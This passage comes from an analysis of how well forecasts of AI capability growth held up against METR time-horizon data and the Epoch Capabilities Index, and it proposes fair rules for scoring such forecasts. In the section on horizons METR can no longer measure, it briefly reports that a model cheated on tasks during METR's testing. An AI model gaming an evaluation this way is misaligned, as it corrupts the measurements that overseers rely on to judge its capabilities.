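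| Zero Shot Press, February 2026 | Four-month doubling | 10 hours, spring 2026 | 17.4 hours | 0.8 too low |
| *AGI Progress Journal*, February 2026 | Accelerating exponential | Over 60 hours, July 2026 | No reliable figure | Unknown |

The two-line forecast extends the faster line from Opus 4.5. This forecast and the four-month line from March 2025 both missed by less than one doubling, which suggests that a constant rate taken from recent data worked best. The curves whose growth rate kept changing missed by about two doublings or more, some too high and some too low. But most of these forecasts were compared with a single model, Mythos Preview, whose true horizon could be half or three times the central estimate. If it were half, the S-curve's error would fall to one doubling and the hyperbola's would be 4.5.

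*METR Time Horizons* also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That forecast is still open, but the ECI showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

### Horizons that METR can no longer measure

Mythos Preview was the newest model on METR's chart when Metavert read the data file in October 2026, and its central estimate was already above METR's 16-hour limit. A second problem is that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks when METR tested it in June. Metavert gives three results for that model, none of which METR endorsed: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the scorer leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

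The forecast of over 60 hours by July therefore cannot be scored. It looks excellent if the correct figure is 71 hours, but is at least 2.4 doublings too high if the figure is 11. The forecast also started from an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which METR corrected to 12 a few weeks later. The same problem applies to Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, Zero Shot Press's forecast of 40 hours for early 2027, and the hyperbola with an exponent of 3, which was due to become infinite on 15 November 2026.

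A test that has become too easy also biases the record against cautious forecasts. If a model solves nearly every task, a scorer can tell that a forecast of 9 hours was too low but can't tell whether a forecast of 200 hours was too high. It will be possible to score forecasts of the 80% horizon for longer, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about 3.1 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

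### One record above the ECI trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch AI had estimated in September a pace of 14 points a year, at which a five-point gain should take more than four months.

Part of such a gap can come from the scoring. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* first reported a score of 166 for Astra. The score later rose to 169, an increase equal to two and a half months of progress at the usual rate, although the model was the same.

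One model's score, even perfectly measured, could not establish a new slope, because a bend in the trend has two unknowns, its date and the slope after it. A line rising 14 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 reaches 168 a year later, six points below Fable 5.2's score. If the trend bent two months before Fable 5.2, the new pace is 50 points a year. If it bent six months before, the pace is 26. If the model was a one-off jump, the pace is still 14. Epoch AI reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. That makes a lucky measurement less likely, but two models released days apart provide almost no evidence about a slope.

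A rough calculation shows how many more models would be enough. Suppose that a leading model appears every two months and that each score has an independent error of about 2 points. The standard error of a slope fitted to n models is

s / [g × √(n(n² − 1)/12)]

where s is the error in each score and g is the gap between models in years. With five models it is 3.8 points a year. If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28, the difference would be 3.7 standard errors, compared with the 2.9 that Andrews's threshold requires. Five models would pass about three times in four, and six almost always. Counting Fable 5.2 as the first, that means four or five more models over eight to ten months. For a pace that had risen by only half, it would take about seven more, over 14 months. Models that share a base model would count for less, so both numbers are minimums.

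The trend in Anthropic's internal version of the index depends heavily on which models are included. METR described the data as a change of slope, to roughly twice the earlier pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data well. Both versions include a speed-up, but they imply different forecasts for 2027.

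### When caution led to forecasts that were too low

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, while a four-month doubling from Opus 4.5 would have given about 48. Cotra stayed close to the long-run trend because it was unclear whether the faster recent rate was real. By March, Cotra expected over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

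Cotra had made a larger error of the same kind in an earlier forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. In a retrospective that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Cotra got spending and chip prices nearly right but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain compounds to about fourfold, and a 200% annual gain to about 240-fold. Cotra had taken the low figure mainly from one study of an image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains had already been made, and had rounded it down further.

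Redwood Research reports another underestimate. Its forecaster had expected AI time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks. They seem to be about 20 times as long.

Caution about fast progress has also proved justified. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was less than a third of that, and scaling up reinforcement learning had not produced a large jump.

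A forecast that is too low leaves the people who rely on it with too little time to prepare. Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.9 hours is about five doublings short of one working month (167 hours). Models would reach that level in November 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in August 2027 if it doubles every four. A government that needs two years to set up a testing regime, and plans for the later date, would start in November 2026 and finish more than a year too late if the faster rate held.

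How much evidence to wait for depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed speed-up. If preparing costs C and avoids a loss of L when the speed-up is real, it is worthwhile once the probability of a real speed-up exceeds C/L. When the loss is ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%. An alarm that is right only 40% of the time, as in the earlier example based on Ho and colleagues' simulations, would then justify preparing but not announcing that progress has sped up. If the loss is only twice the cost, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same alarm would not justify preparing.

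### A fair scoring rule

The Financial Bubble Experiment fixed its forecasts in advance but did not define what would count as success. For an AI forecast, that definition has to specify the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into METR horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's data on its own research work implied about 12 minutes. Both figures could be right, because real research is messier than METR's tasks. But if a forecast had promised only "day-long tasks", the forecaster could claim success by citing the 26.7 hours, and a critic could cite the 12 minutes as proof of failure.

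Vaguely defined events cause the same problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra revisited a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. On inspection, the result was more ambiguous than it had seemed after a run of AI proofs, when the prediction looked plainly wrong.

The scorer should also fix the window. A forecaster could state values for six and 12 months ahead, and the scorer would use every leading model measured in each period. The forecast's score is

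1 − (average error of the forecast)/(average error of the baseline)

with errors in doublings. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that merely equals the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The baseline should be a simple curve that everyone can calculate on the day of the forecast, such as the long-run exponential extended from the latest record. Against a seven-month line that starts from GPT-5, the August 2025 hyperbola scores 0.45 if the window ends in February 2026 and −0.20 if it ends in April. The four-month line scores 0.48 over the longer window. Anyone free to choose the end date could declare the hyperbola a success or a failure.

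Measuring growth from a common starting model also removes some error. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent mistake in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times hardly changed. Scorers can avoid most of this error by comparing growth on one version of the suite.

Forecasts given as ranges should be scored with a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Fithian used such rules to compare ways of estimating horizons. For a range meant to hold the outcome 60% of the time, one proper rule adds the width of the range to five times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide. If the true horizon at the end of 2026 were 100 hours, the range would miss by 1.3 doublings and score about 8. A range of 10 to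 160 hours would score 4, because it is 4 doublings wide and would contain the outcome.

Every forecast has to stay on the list, including withdrawn forecasts and those that nobody can score because the test became too easy. Models released within the same few months should count as one observation, since a single advance can improve them all. The period from March 2025 to September 2026 contains only three separate six-month windows, and in the last one METR's tasks were already too easy for the leading models.
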